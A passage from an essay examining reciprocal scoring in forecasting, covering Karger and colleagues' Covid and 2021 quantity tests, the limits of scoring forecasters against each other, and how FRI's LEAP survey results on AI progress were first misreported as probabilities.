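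Karger and colleagues acknowledge this danger and answer that people should not expect bias from forecasters with strong records. That is reasonable for questions like the ones in those records, but we are trying to find out whether such forecasters are also unbiased about extinction.

### How the method performed

In the first test, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, including Covid cases in New York, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery. On their middle estimates, the first two groups were equally accurate, and both beat the third. When the researchers scored the full ranges, the second group did slightly worse than the first.

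So for short-range questions with plenty of data, trying to match good forecasters is nearly as useful as trying to be right. This is expected, because the easiest way to guess what a superforecaster will say about the temperature in Sydney is to look up the actual temperature.

The second test used questions that nobody could score. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters predicted American Covid deaths with and without 13 policies or bundles of policies, such as a mask mandate or a three-week stay-at-home order. The teams could not communicate with each other, but they ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of .83. Together they expected the stay-at-home order to save the most lives of any single policy, and a $20 billion vaccine prize to save almost none that year. Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the small effect of banning only large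 gatherings, but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders.

The forecasters also predicted how many people would die if policy didn't suddenly change, and that question did get an answer.

| American Covid deaths | Pooled median forecast | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 280,000 | 379,000 |
| 2021 | 110,000 | 317,000 by 29 September |

By the end of September, deaths in 2021 had already passed 300,000, a total that the pooled forecast gave only a 5% chance of exceeding. We know about this error only because people counted the deaths. Reciprocal scoring can't detect such an error if both teams make it. If the other team's median was also near 110,000, a forecaster who had said 400,000 would have been much closer to the truth but received a much smaller prize.

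Agreement between teams shows that forecasters reason alike, but they may do so because they are all close to the truth or because they share a mistake. The two teams had similar backgrounds and training, read many of the same epidemiological models, and had the same reason to think about what the others would say. For a question about extinction, we will have no count we can use to determine which explanation is right.

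Even so, 12 of the 19 participants who completed an anonymous survey afterwards said they had always forecast what they believed. The other seven said their forecasts differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average. Some thought the other team might be biased. Seven people chose as a reason that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, "even if it was objectively inaccurate".

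A difference of 15% hardly matters for the effect of a mask mandate or for extinction, where estimates differ by factors of ten or more. But the temptation could be greater with extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the method relies on two conditions: effort brings people closer to the truth, and there is no easier way to guess what others will say. They doubt the first holds for AI extinction because there is so little evidence to find. The second stopped holding once FRI published the XPT's medians. In a new tournament, someone who wanted the prize could start from 0.38% or 3% and adjust it slightly. Estimates might then converge over the years even if nobody had learned anything.

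The result also depends on whose forecasts each group has to predict. If superforecasters predicted other superforecasters, and experts other experts, both groups could score almost perfectly while their estimates still differed by a factor of eight. If each group predicted the other, a good score would show that it understood the other side, but the participants in FRI's 2023 collaboration already understood each other's views and still disagreed.

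Reciprocal scoring would also penalize the worried XPT participants who overestimated other people's forecasts of AI risk. The penalty would be fair because they misjudged their colleagues, but their own estimates of extinction risk could still be right.

### When a forecast of opinions looks like a probability

Readers can also mistake predictions of what others will think for probabilities of the event itself. In 2025 FRI launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of several hundred computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid version, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days. Respondents were asked to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each version as the closest match to reality at the end of 2030.

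The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. FRI first reported this as a 23% chance that rapid progress would happen. After readers objected, it corrected the wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose that description.

The two statements can differ widely, as in elections. A candidate whom a pollster expects to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning. In the LEAP survey, one expert might be certain that 23% of the panel in 2030 will choose "rapid" and most of the rest "moderate". Another might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone chooses "rapid", and otherwise expect nobody to. Both could give 23% as the expected share, but that figure is also a probability of rapid progress only for the second expert.

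The survey had no question about the experts' probabilities, so nobody could recover them from the answers afterwards. The same could happen with extinction, because a forecaster who predicts that a panel's median will be 3% may personally believe 0.1% or 30%. Anyone who wants to use that person's credence has to ask for it separately, and for extinction nobody can reward an honest answer by checking it against the outcome.
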